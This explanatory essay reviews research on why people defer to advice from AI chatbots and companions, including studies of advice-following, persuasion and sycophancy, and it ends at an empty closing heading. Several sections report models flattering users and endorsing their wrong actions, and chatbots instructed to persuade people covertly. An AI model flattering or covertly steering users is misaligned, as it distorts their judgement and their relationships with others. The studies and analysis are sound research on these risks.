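# The psychological authority of AI advisers and companions, and how they can displace independent judgement and professional care

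## What does it mean for an AI to have psychological authority?

An adviser has psychological authority when a person accepts its word as a reason to believe or act, without weighing the matter afresh. People have long granted this authority to doctors, clergy, teachers and older relatives, and many now grant some of it to chatbots, programs that reply in ordinary language to what a user types or says. Most of these chatbots are general-purpose assistants, built for many tasks, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An AI companion is a chatbot designed to be, or used as, a friend, partner or confidant, so a general-purpose assistant can become one without any change to its software.

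People confided in computers well before computers could tell them much. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA picked out keywords in the user's sentence and turned the sentence into a question or a prompt, without understanding it. If a user complained about their mother, for example, it asked to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program and knew what it was, but she still asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. The episode disturbed Weizenbaum, who later wrote a book against handing human judgement over to machines. ELIZA gave almost no advice, so users had little to defer to. Deference is a harder question with present systems, because they give substantive answers that are often correct, and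 listening to them is often sensible.

### Belief, action and the good doctor

Authority in this sense is narrower than influence. If a friend sets out the arguments for selling a house and the owner thinks them over and sells, the friend has influenced the decision. The friend has exercised authority if the owner sells because the friend said to. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority's directive replaces some of a person's own reasons, whereas the person weighs ordinary advice alongside those reasons. Some chatbot users recognise this kind of deference in themselves. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a national poll of US adults, found that 39% of users of language models (the systems behind chatbots) said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves.

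An adviser can have authority over what someone believes or over what they do. The two usually occur together, but a patient may believe a surgeon's diagnosis and still refuse the operation, and an exhausted parent may follow a sleep consultant's timetable with no opinion on the theory behind it. A chatbot has the first kind of authority when a user believes its claim that "your manager is trying to push you out", and the second when the user follows its advice to "resign on Friday". Researchers can count resignations fairly easily. A changed belief about a manager or a husband is harder to detect, because it may produce no visible act for months and then affect many acts at once.

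Deference can still be reasonable, since someone with chest pain cannot go to medical school first. On Raz's account, an authority is justified when people who follow it act better on the reasons that already apply to them than they would by working things out alone. A competent cardiologist meets this standard on heart problems but has no special claim to meet it on the patient's marriage. Patients can seldom check this directly, because judging a cardiologist's reasoning takes a cardiologist's training, so they rely on indirect safeguards. The doctor has a track record that examiners and colleagues have checked, and can lose a licence or face a court for negligent advice. Law and professional custom also impose a duty of care, so the doctor must put the patient's interest first and sometimes act on it unasked. The patient can also get a second opinion.

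For a chatbot these supports are patchy. A model may have an excellent record on medical examination questions, while nobody has tracked whether its advice to leave a marriage was good. An injured user can try to sue the company, but no board can strike the chatbot off a register, and how far the company owes its users a duty like a doctor's is disputed. A second opinion from another chatbot is easy to get, but companies train their models on much of the same writing, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors who examined the patient separately.

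Psychological authority therefore describes what the user does. Whether the adviser has earned it is a separate question, and the answer can differ between subjects within a single conversation.

### Adviser, companion, interpreter

A chatbot acts as an adviser when it answers a question about what to do. It acts as a companion when the user comes to it for company, comfort or someone to confide in. It acts as an interpreter when it tells the user what events, other people's behaviour or the user's own experiences mean.

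Dana, a hypothetical user, works in a hospital billing office. In March she asks a general-purpose assistant whether to accept a transfer to another branch. It compares the pay and the commute and suggests she accept, and she can check most of what it wrote. After the transfer she knows nobody at the new branch, and by May she is telling the assistant about her day most evenings and getting kind replies. In July she pastes in some short messages from a colleague and asks what he really means. The assistant suggests that he may feel threatened by her. A week later she describes a lunch she wasn't invited to and asks whether the whole office has turned against her.

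By July the assistant has become an interpreter, though Dana never decided to make it one. She is in a worse position than in March, when the facts lay outside the conversation, in a payslip and a bus timetable. Now the only evidence is her own account, her colleague has no chance to give his, and the assistant's answer will shape what she notices at work the next morning. She also has some reason to believe the assistant, because it gave her good advice about the transfer.

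### How a chatbot is made

Companies build chatbots in two broad stages. They first train a model, in effect a huge mathematical function with adjustable numbers, to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After each error, they correct the numbers. The resulting model can plausibly continue a medical leaflet or a love letter, but it has no consistent way of responding when a person asks it something.

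In the second stage of training, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers commonly use those choices to train a preference model, which predicts which answers people would choose. They then use its scores as a reward to train the chatbot to give such answers. Another AI can also do the judging. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes part of Claude's training in which Claude wrote two responses to each invented request for relationship guidance, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they fitted a written statement of how the model should behave.

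The judge in this process sees an answer but not what happened to the person who followed it, which matters for authority. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, but people then use them for months. A doctor learns something from the patient who comes back worse, and this kind of training has no obvious equivalent.

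Memory lets a chatbot carry material from one conversation into later ones. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a set of saved notes. A year later, according to Tokenfeed's blog post *ChatGPT now dreams about you specifically*, OpenAI added a background process that reviews past conversations and creates memories automatically. Users also personalise the product themselves. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them and 19% had named it.

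In a four-week study, Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model with access to their earlier chats and others a model without it. The access made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. An adviser that can draw on details of a user's life, such as last month's quarrel, may still carry more weight than a stranger, but this result is some evidence against that.

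### What earlier advisers could not offer

Books, helplines, horoscopes and family doctors have all held psychological authority over people. A chatbot differs first in being available at any hour and showing no sign of fatigue when someone keeps returning to the same problem. "AI is endlessly patient and always polite," one respondent told the Imagining the Digital Future Center, and a fifth of those surveyed said their AI was at times more reliable than friends or family. Chatbots are also cheap. Anthropic found users telling Claude that they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. For them, the realistic alternative may have been no advice at all, rather than a good doctor.

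In the same survey, 39% said they had told AI things they would not tell other people, yet only 31% placed a lot of trust or complete trust in the confidentiality of those conversations. Many seem to value privacy from people they know, and from consequences. One respondent described AI as a place to voice suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Such disclosure is easy because the AI has no duty to act on it, whereas a clinician would have one.

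A single chatbot can also advise a person on many subjects. Someone with a legal problem, a sore knee and a religious doubt used to need three advisers, and could trust one without trusting the others. Among the surveyed users, 39% had used AI to think about career or education, 31% to deal with major family issues, 30% with legal matters and 26% to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs; 11% had consulted it about how to vote. About half (53%) regularly used only one chatbot. A person who trusts a chatbot because it helped with a tax form can therefore come to trust its explanation of why their sister has stopped calling, without considering whether it is as reliable on that subject. Its tone gives them little warning that nobody has tested it there.

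Until recently, users had to ask an AI assistant for help. Personal agents, assistants that act on a user's behalf across email, calendars and other accounts, can act with less prompting. OpenAI introduced its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 as a rival to Meta's Muse, and made them available to more users in December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot keeps working after the user closes the chat and can monitor a project and suggest or complete the next step, though it asks for approval before sensitive actions. Both Muse and Dot can access a user's emails, logins and calendar events, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). OpenAI's Fidji Simo had earlier described the aim in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, writing of assistants that understand people's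 goals and help "without waiting for you to prompt them", as the assistants of the wealthy always have.

That is convenient, but it also means the agent helps choose what deserves the user's attention, before it gives any advice. When users type a question themselves, they have already decided that the subject is worth asking about.

### How many people, and how often

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese account of its developer conference. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Rainie and Anderson's poll in May found that 65% had used a language model in the past week alone. Differences in samples and wording probably explain most of this gap, since three months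 of growth can hardly account for it.

Estimates of emotional use vary even more. In the Pew survey, one adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support, and The Next Web reports Pew's figure for companionship as 4%. Of the 2,028 UK adults whom Kirk and colleagues recruited to match the census, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of that use involved general-purpose assistants, and little involved products made for companionship. The Imagining the Digital Future Center puts the figure at 27% of online American adults, but it counts anyone who had used a language model within a six-month period for at least one of seven purposes. These include amusement as well as romantic chat, so the figure is a poor measure of emotional support.

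Estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support depend as much on who is counted as on what they are asked. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a rate of 2.7% among more than 24,000 students in England. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a rate of nearly a third in an Israeli study, but that study counted only adults who already used generative AI.

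Companies' chat logs give much smaller shares than most of the surveys. Anthropic filtered a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of those, users sought personal guidance, meaning they asked what they should do in their own personal lives. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

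The figures differ mainly because surveys count people, while logs count conversations or messages. Zhao and colleagues measured both among 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States. Only 20.2% said they had never used AI for social purposes, so about four in five had, yet relationships and personal reflection made up just 3.2% of the conversations collected. If each conversation had an independent 3.2% chance of being personal, about 80% of people would have at least one personal conversation in fifty (1 − 0.968⁵⁰). Real use is less even, since some people confide every night and others never do, but the calculation shows how most people can have had personal conversations even though these make up a small share of the total.

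Differences in definition widen the gap. Anthropic left out requests for general information, so the 6% excludes a user who reads up on burnout with Claude and then resigns. Logs also cover only one company's customers, who are not a representative sample of any country's population, while surveys depend on what people remember and will admit to.

Even a perfect count of conversations seeking guidance would not measure how much the answers influenced people. Dana's question about the transfer and her question about the office would each count as one conversation. Anthropic could classify what its users asked, but it could not tell from transcripts alone whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom they would have asked instead.

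## Why do people follow an AI's advice, and how often?

Psychologists measured how far advice moves people long before anyone could ask a chatbot for it. In the standard experiment a participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then answers again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person moves after hearing it:

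weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, hears an adviser say 80 and settles on 60. The weight given to the advice is (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it outright gives 1. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl note in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) that people usually discount advice and stay too close to their own first answer. If people readily follow a chatbot's advice, that departure from the usual pattern needs explaining.

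The measure works less well for personal dilemmas, such as whether to leave a husband, because the answer isn't a number. A researcher can use a slider from "stay" to "leave" instead, but nobody can look up the correct position, so a large movement may be wise or foolish. The formula also fails when the adviser agrees with the person, because it then divides by zero, although agreement may be what turns a vague intention into a decision. And someone who thinks through the adviser's reasons can get the same score of 0.5 as someone who moves halfway towards the advice out of trust, though only the second person is deferring.

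### A trial of personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied the question more directly by asking people what they had done. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025 they recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Each participant chose a topic from health, careers and relationships and answered some questions about it. Most then discussed it for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most widely used models at the time.

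The researchers varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific or general advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. Combining these choices produced eight versions of the instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants returned and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

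In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two instructions made no reliable difference. People followed advice about health (73.0%) more often than advice about careers (64.8%). They followed advice most often when their problems were moderately severe, but even among people with very severe problems, 62% reported doing what the chatbot suggested. People did not follow high-stakes advice detectably less often than low-stakes advice, with stakes judged by how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the suggested action was.

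Luettgau and colleagues suspect that people fail to adjust how much they rely on AI advice to what is at stake. That may be right, but sensible users could produce the same pattern. For example, advice to have a doctor look at a lump is high-stakes, and most people ought to take it.

In the trial's control group, where people had only chatted about a hobby, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. This is odd, but part of the explanation is that GPT-4o gives advice whatever the subject. It made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange in the hobby conversations, so someone who tried a bread recipe could truthfully say they had followed its advice. Others may have misremembered, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Self-reports cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

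The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore a safer guide than the 75.6%, but even the gap is hard to interpret, because the personal conversations contained more advice and covered more serious subjects. Nobody knows how many participants would have done the same thing without the chatbot. For example, a man who had been meaning to ring his brother for a month would count as having followed advice if he rang after GPT-4o suggested it.

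Very little of the advice was dangerous. A second model screened every reply and made GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand, they judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, just under 1%, would have seen at least one. The exact rate is uncertain because the professionals whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed about what counted as harmful. The trial also studied members of the general public who had one conversation each, so it is weak evidence about someone in crisis who talks to a chatbot every night.

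The advice also left people no better off than talking about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Personalised advice did a little better than unpersonalised advice, but no better than the hobby chat. People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. It may only show that motivated people are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. In every group, roughly 6–8% of people got measurably worse on short scales for depression or anxiety.

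Short-term improvements in well-being are easier to find. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), brief chats about emotional topics improved people's momentary well-being compared with writing a journal. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues had no group that went without a conversation, so it compared personal advice with pleasant conversation, which is a harder test than comparing it with no conversation.

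### Real decisions and wrong answers

Researchers can avoid relying on self-report by observing people's decisions about money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. Participants rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but average donations were similar, at £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

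One explanation is that ChatGPT moved its advice towards what the person was already inclined to give, which left little for the advice to change. When it named a sum, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers put the decision to the model directly, with no user, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. The experiment does not rule out influence, because some people may have raised their donation while others lowered it, and the statistical evidence that AI advice made no difference compared with no advice was weak. It does show that people can think highly of an adviser without changing their decision.

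Questions of fact give nearly the opposite result. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let participants decline to answer. They chose questions the AI would answer wrongly, because people who follow good advice may simply be acting rationally. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

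Paying people ten cents for a right answer and charging them ten cents for a wrong one helped somewhat. They consulted the AI less, but those with access to it still got only 17% of answers right, compared with 33% for people without it. Showing the advice automatically, as search engines now do, made no real difference to the pattern.

These questions are deliberately unrepresentative. Stronger models correctly answered most of the ones the researchers checked, and a person who trusts a current model on ordinary facts will usually do well. The worry is that "I don't know" disappears as an answer. It is often the only honest answer to why a friend has stopped ringing, yet a chatbot can always supply another. In the extreme case, called authority projection, a user routinely ranks an AI's judgement above their own.

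Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the general tendency to follow an AI's advice "cognitive surrender". Their participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's report *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. People who trusted AI more surrendered more, as did people who scored lower on reasoning ability or who enjoyed thinking less. Shaw and Nave propose that AI now forms a third system of human thought beside intuition and deliberation, as Wharton Executive Education (2026) explains. The results don't require a third system to explain them, because people have always copied answers from sources they thought were reliable.

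### Distrust that changes little

All this is hard to reconcile with a long line of research on distrust of algorithms. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's habit of abandoning an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. But four years later Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", a preference for algorithmic over human judgement. Newer work has not resolved the disagreement. *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions*, a pilot study from Utrecht University, found that people trusted identical cybersecurity advice less when they thought it came from an AI.

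Much of the conflict disappears when we separate what people say about an adviser from what they do after hearing its advice. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, distinguishes trust from trusting behaviour in this way. In the experiments reported in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice.

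Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found the same split with everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then discovers it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but moved just as far towards advice attributed to the AI as towards advice attributed to the philosopher.

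Their second experiment bears on algorithm aversion. Participants first asked an "AdviceAI" about their own problems, and half of them got absurd replies. For example, it advised one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated this version's advice −33 and the competent version's 38. Both versions then gave the same sensible advice about a dilemma such as the laptop, and people who had seen the absurd replies shifted about as much as those who had not. Participants seem to have judged the new advice itself and largely disregarded the adviser's record.

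On this evidence, perceived objectivity is a weak explanation for why people defer to AI. Maier's participants rated ChatGPT as more rational than a person, and in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, even a flattering chatbot could seem objective to people. But these ratings predict behaviour poorly. A reputation for objectivity may influence whom people ask for advice more than whether they follow it.

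In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users followed the advice more often than other participants. Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, predict that religious people will be more open to AI advice, even though religious institutions have resisted it. They suggest that religion encourages a habit of consulting others on moral questions. The trial's result for believers is consistent with this, but believers may instead have brought problems that were easier to act on.

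### Fluency, tone, tailoring and warmth

Fluency may explain why people follow a chatbot's advice, since a chatbot can produce a well-formed answer to almost anything. The film experiments are consistent with this, but they included no halting or badly written adviser, so perhaps any answer on the screen would have had the same effect. Landes and colleagues' third experiment gives a reason to doubt that fluency is enough. Some participants read advice to sell the laptop online on the grounds that laptops can become sentient and might resent a low price. The advice was fluently written but failed to persuade participants, who moved about seven points away from the recommendation on a 100-point scale. The researchers had not predicted this backfire, so its size is uncertain.

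A confident tone could matter too, because people partly infer an adviser's expertise from confidence. The most direct test comes from a study of persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which counted emphatic words and hedges in thousands of conversations. The AI used fewer of both than the human persuaders, and adjusting for them left its persuasive advantage intact. However, an earlier study traced part of an AI's advantage to emphatic wording, so the question remains open. Word counts also miss some of what makes an answer sound confident. For example, a numbered plan without hedges sounds confident even if it contains no emphatic words.

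In Luettgau and colleagues' randomised trial, personalisation raised the rate at which people followed a chatbot's advice by about four percentage points. The effect is small, and the lower end of its plausible range is close to zero. The personalised chatbot did not give more advice, so the most likely explanation is that its advice fitted people better. For example, a suggestion to exercise before work is useless to a night nurse, and a chatbot that has her shift schedule can avoid making it. If so, part of the effect is people sensibly following more suitable advice. The researchers think the effect could be larger in products that remember months of conversation, though Kirk and colleagues' result on memory gives some reason to doubt this.

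The evidence that warmth leads people to follow advice is weaker. Overall sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree more than is warranted, did not predict whether participants in Luettgau's study followed advice. When the researchers later split the measure into its parts, flattery and approval-seeking did predict it, but this was one of several exploratory analyses, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which trust depended on whether the AI's style suited the seriousness of the situation, and not simply on friendliness. Warmth may well bring people back to a chatbot, which gives it more chances to advise them, but studying a single conversation cannot show whether it does.

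### Relief from a hard choice

Krügel and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people follow the advice more because of the question they face than because of the chatbot. They asked 1,269 Americans the "bridge" version of the trolley problem, which is whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read advice for or against pushing. The advice either included an argument or was a bare recommendation, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

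The advice had a very large effect. When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger and gave reasons, 70% of participants thought it right to push, compared with 27% when it advised against pushing and gave reasons. When ChatGPT gave the same advice without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. Advice from the moral advisor produced similar gaps, with or without reasons. Participants found advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but they were no more likely to follow it.

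Krügel and colleagues conclude that people find dilemmas burdensome, take almost any advice that relieves the burden, and justify following it afterwards. They point out that people who had followed ChatGPT's advice gave it less moral authority than followers of the moral advisor gave theirs, but found the same advice more plausible, as if to make up the difference. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers only people who had followed the advice, and those who follow a chatbot may differ from those who follow a moral advisor. The researchers also didn't measure relief or test an easy question, where there would be no burden to relieve.

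Landes and colleagues' laptop dilemma comes closer to an easy question, since few people worry much about choosing a second-hand laptop, and there too a bare recommendation worked about as well as one with good reasons. They suggest that people check whether a recommendation "seems good enough" and follow it unless something is obviously wrong. This explains both why good reasons made little difference and why people rejected sentient laptops. A theory that people grasp at any advice does not explain that rejection. If people followed advice mainly to escape a burden, those with the worst problems should also have followed it most, but in Luettgau's trial they followed it least. The comparison is loose, though, because acting on advice about a failing marriage is much harder than moving a slider.

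This kind of checking rule is reasonable for choosing a restaurant, but less so when users don't know what an obvious error would look like, as is often the case with personal questions.

### Advice and persuasion

An adviser answers a person's question, while a persuader tries to lead a person to a conclusion chosen in advance. A chatbot can do either, depending on its instructions, and two studies of donations illustrate the difference. In Maier's study, ChatGPT was given no outcome to aim for, and donations did not detectably change. Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children from people who had just received a £1 bonus. It increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence.

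The same researchers tested how far persuasion could shift political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI shifted ratings 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 more than canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters' results did not improve significantly after eight hours of coaching in which they could practise against the same AI.

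When the AI was limited to human typing speed and message length, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed, and across all the groups the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

This need not contradict the moral-advice experiments, in which reasons added nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether each claim persuades by its content or whether a long list makes a case look strong. If the length of the list persuades people, they are again accepting what seems good enough, which the AI is very good at producing. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

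Persuasion in daily life is harder still. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. The covert arguments shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

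The chatbot rarely had an opening to make its arguments. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, the subject never came up for 40% of the group. This only partly explains the small overall effect, because the estimated effect on people the arguments did reach was still just 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is weak persuasion, yet users still noticed it. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that argued harder, or trained the slant into the model, might have a larger effect, but at a greater risk of discovery.

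Velez and colleagues reach a fairly reassuring conclusion about elections, which seems sound. They cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included a request for a voting recommendation. But personal guidance is much more common, accounting for roughly 6% of conversations in Anthropic's earlier sample. In those conversations the user raises the subject, supplies the details and asks what to do, so a chatbot with slanted views on marriage or medication would have plenty of opportunities to pass them on.

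## What does a flattering adviser do to a person's judgement?

A chatbot can give slanted advice about a marriage without a hidden agenda, simply by favouring the user. Early research on sycophancy looked mainly for agreement with users' false statements, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France, which anyone can check in an atlas.

Social sycophancy is sycophancy towards a person's actions, perspective or self-image. It often concerns questions that can't be settled by looking up a fact, such as whether someone was right to skip a sister's wedding. It can occur even when the model contradicts the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model that replies "You did what's right for you". A test that only counted agreement would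 miss this, although the reply is probably what the user hoped to hear. The reply may also be true, since people sometimes blame themselves when they have done nothing wrong. Because one answer proves little, researchers have to look for a bias towards affirming users across thousands of answers.

### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Science*, measured this lean with the action endorsement rate. It counts only replies that take a clear position on what the user did or plans to do:

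action endorsement rate = replies that affirm the action ÷ (replies that affirm it + replies that do not)

The researchers tested 11 models. Four were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Anyone can download the other seven, which came from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models responded to 3,027 requests for advice that professional columnists or Reddit users had also answered. They also judged 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers used only posts whose writers had lost the vote. Finally, the models responded to 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

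| Material | People's rate | Models' average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% | 77% and 94% |
| Posts that lost the Reddit vote | 0%, by selection | 51% | 18% and 79% |
| Statements about harmful acts | not measured | 47% | 22% and 71% |

The range for the Reddit posts comes from The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

The paper's best-known finding is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. On requests for advice, the gap was 48 points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the 47 isn't really a gap, because nobody measured how people would respond to the harmful statements.

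The rate also leaves out most replies, because they took no explicit side. According to the counts in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study, such replies made up 57% to 86% of each model's responses to requests for advice and 68% of the human responses. With them included, GPT-4o openly endorsed the user's action 19% of the time, compared with 12% for people, but openly disapproved only 2% of the time, compared with 19% for people. Some models, led by DeepSeek and GPT-5, openly endorsed users' actions far more often than people did, in roughly four replies out of ten. None of the 11 models disapproved in more than about 7% of its replies.

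The Reddit result is weaker evidence. The forum had judged every poster in the set to be in the wrong, so a model could err only by siding with the poster, and a model answering at random would have done that half the time. An average of 51% could therefore reflect either a bias towards posters or poor judgement. Including posts where the forum had sided with the poster would have helped to distinguish the two.

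### Three experiments

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the two that used written scenarios, participants imagined themselves as the narrator in one of four quarrels. Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o's response had supported the narrator. In one quarrel, a man announces his wife's six-week pregnancy to his family at Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong, and wrote a message to the other person. They then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

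In the other experiment, participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers used two versions of the chatbot, both running on GPT-4o. They instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The table shows how people who got the flattering replies differed from those who got the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale and as a percentage of the critical group's average.

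| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, varying the style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Scenarios, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people knew far more about their own quarrel than the chatbot did. In the scenarios, the messages participants wrote to the other person were consistent with the ratings. Among people who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

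People also preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality. In the style and live-chat experiments, they trusted the flattering AI 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Companies that train models on users' approval may therefore end up rewarding flattery.

### Why style and labels made no difference

In one scenario experiment, the researchers tested the effect of warmth by having half of the replies rewritten in the voice of a close friend. The friendly version began with "Hey there" but delivered the same verdict as the plain one. The style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so people seem to have responded to the verdict rather than the warmth.

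In the other scenario experiment, the researchers told participants that the same text came from either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed person more and rated the advice more highly, but flattery affected them about as much whichever source they thought it came from. Landes and colleagues similarly found that attributing an AI's advice to a philosopher raised people's ratings of it but made little difference to its influence on them.

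Explicitly warning people about a chatbot's flattery did little to reduce its influence in a study by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a flattering version of GPT-4o. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Another banner, which warned that the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong, made people trust it slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. But it did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The study could have missed a small benefit. A general warning may fail because users still don't know whether the chatbot is flattering them now, or what a fairer adviser would have said.

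Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. They conclude that a reputation for objectivity makes flattery more dangerous. They may be right, but participants judged the adviser's objectivity after it had given its verdict, and people who already felt sure they were right may have found it fair-minded for that reason. In the live chat, few people mentioned objectivity unprompted, and about as many did so after flattery (7%) as after criticism (8%).

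### Whose verdict is the right one?

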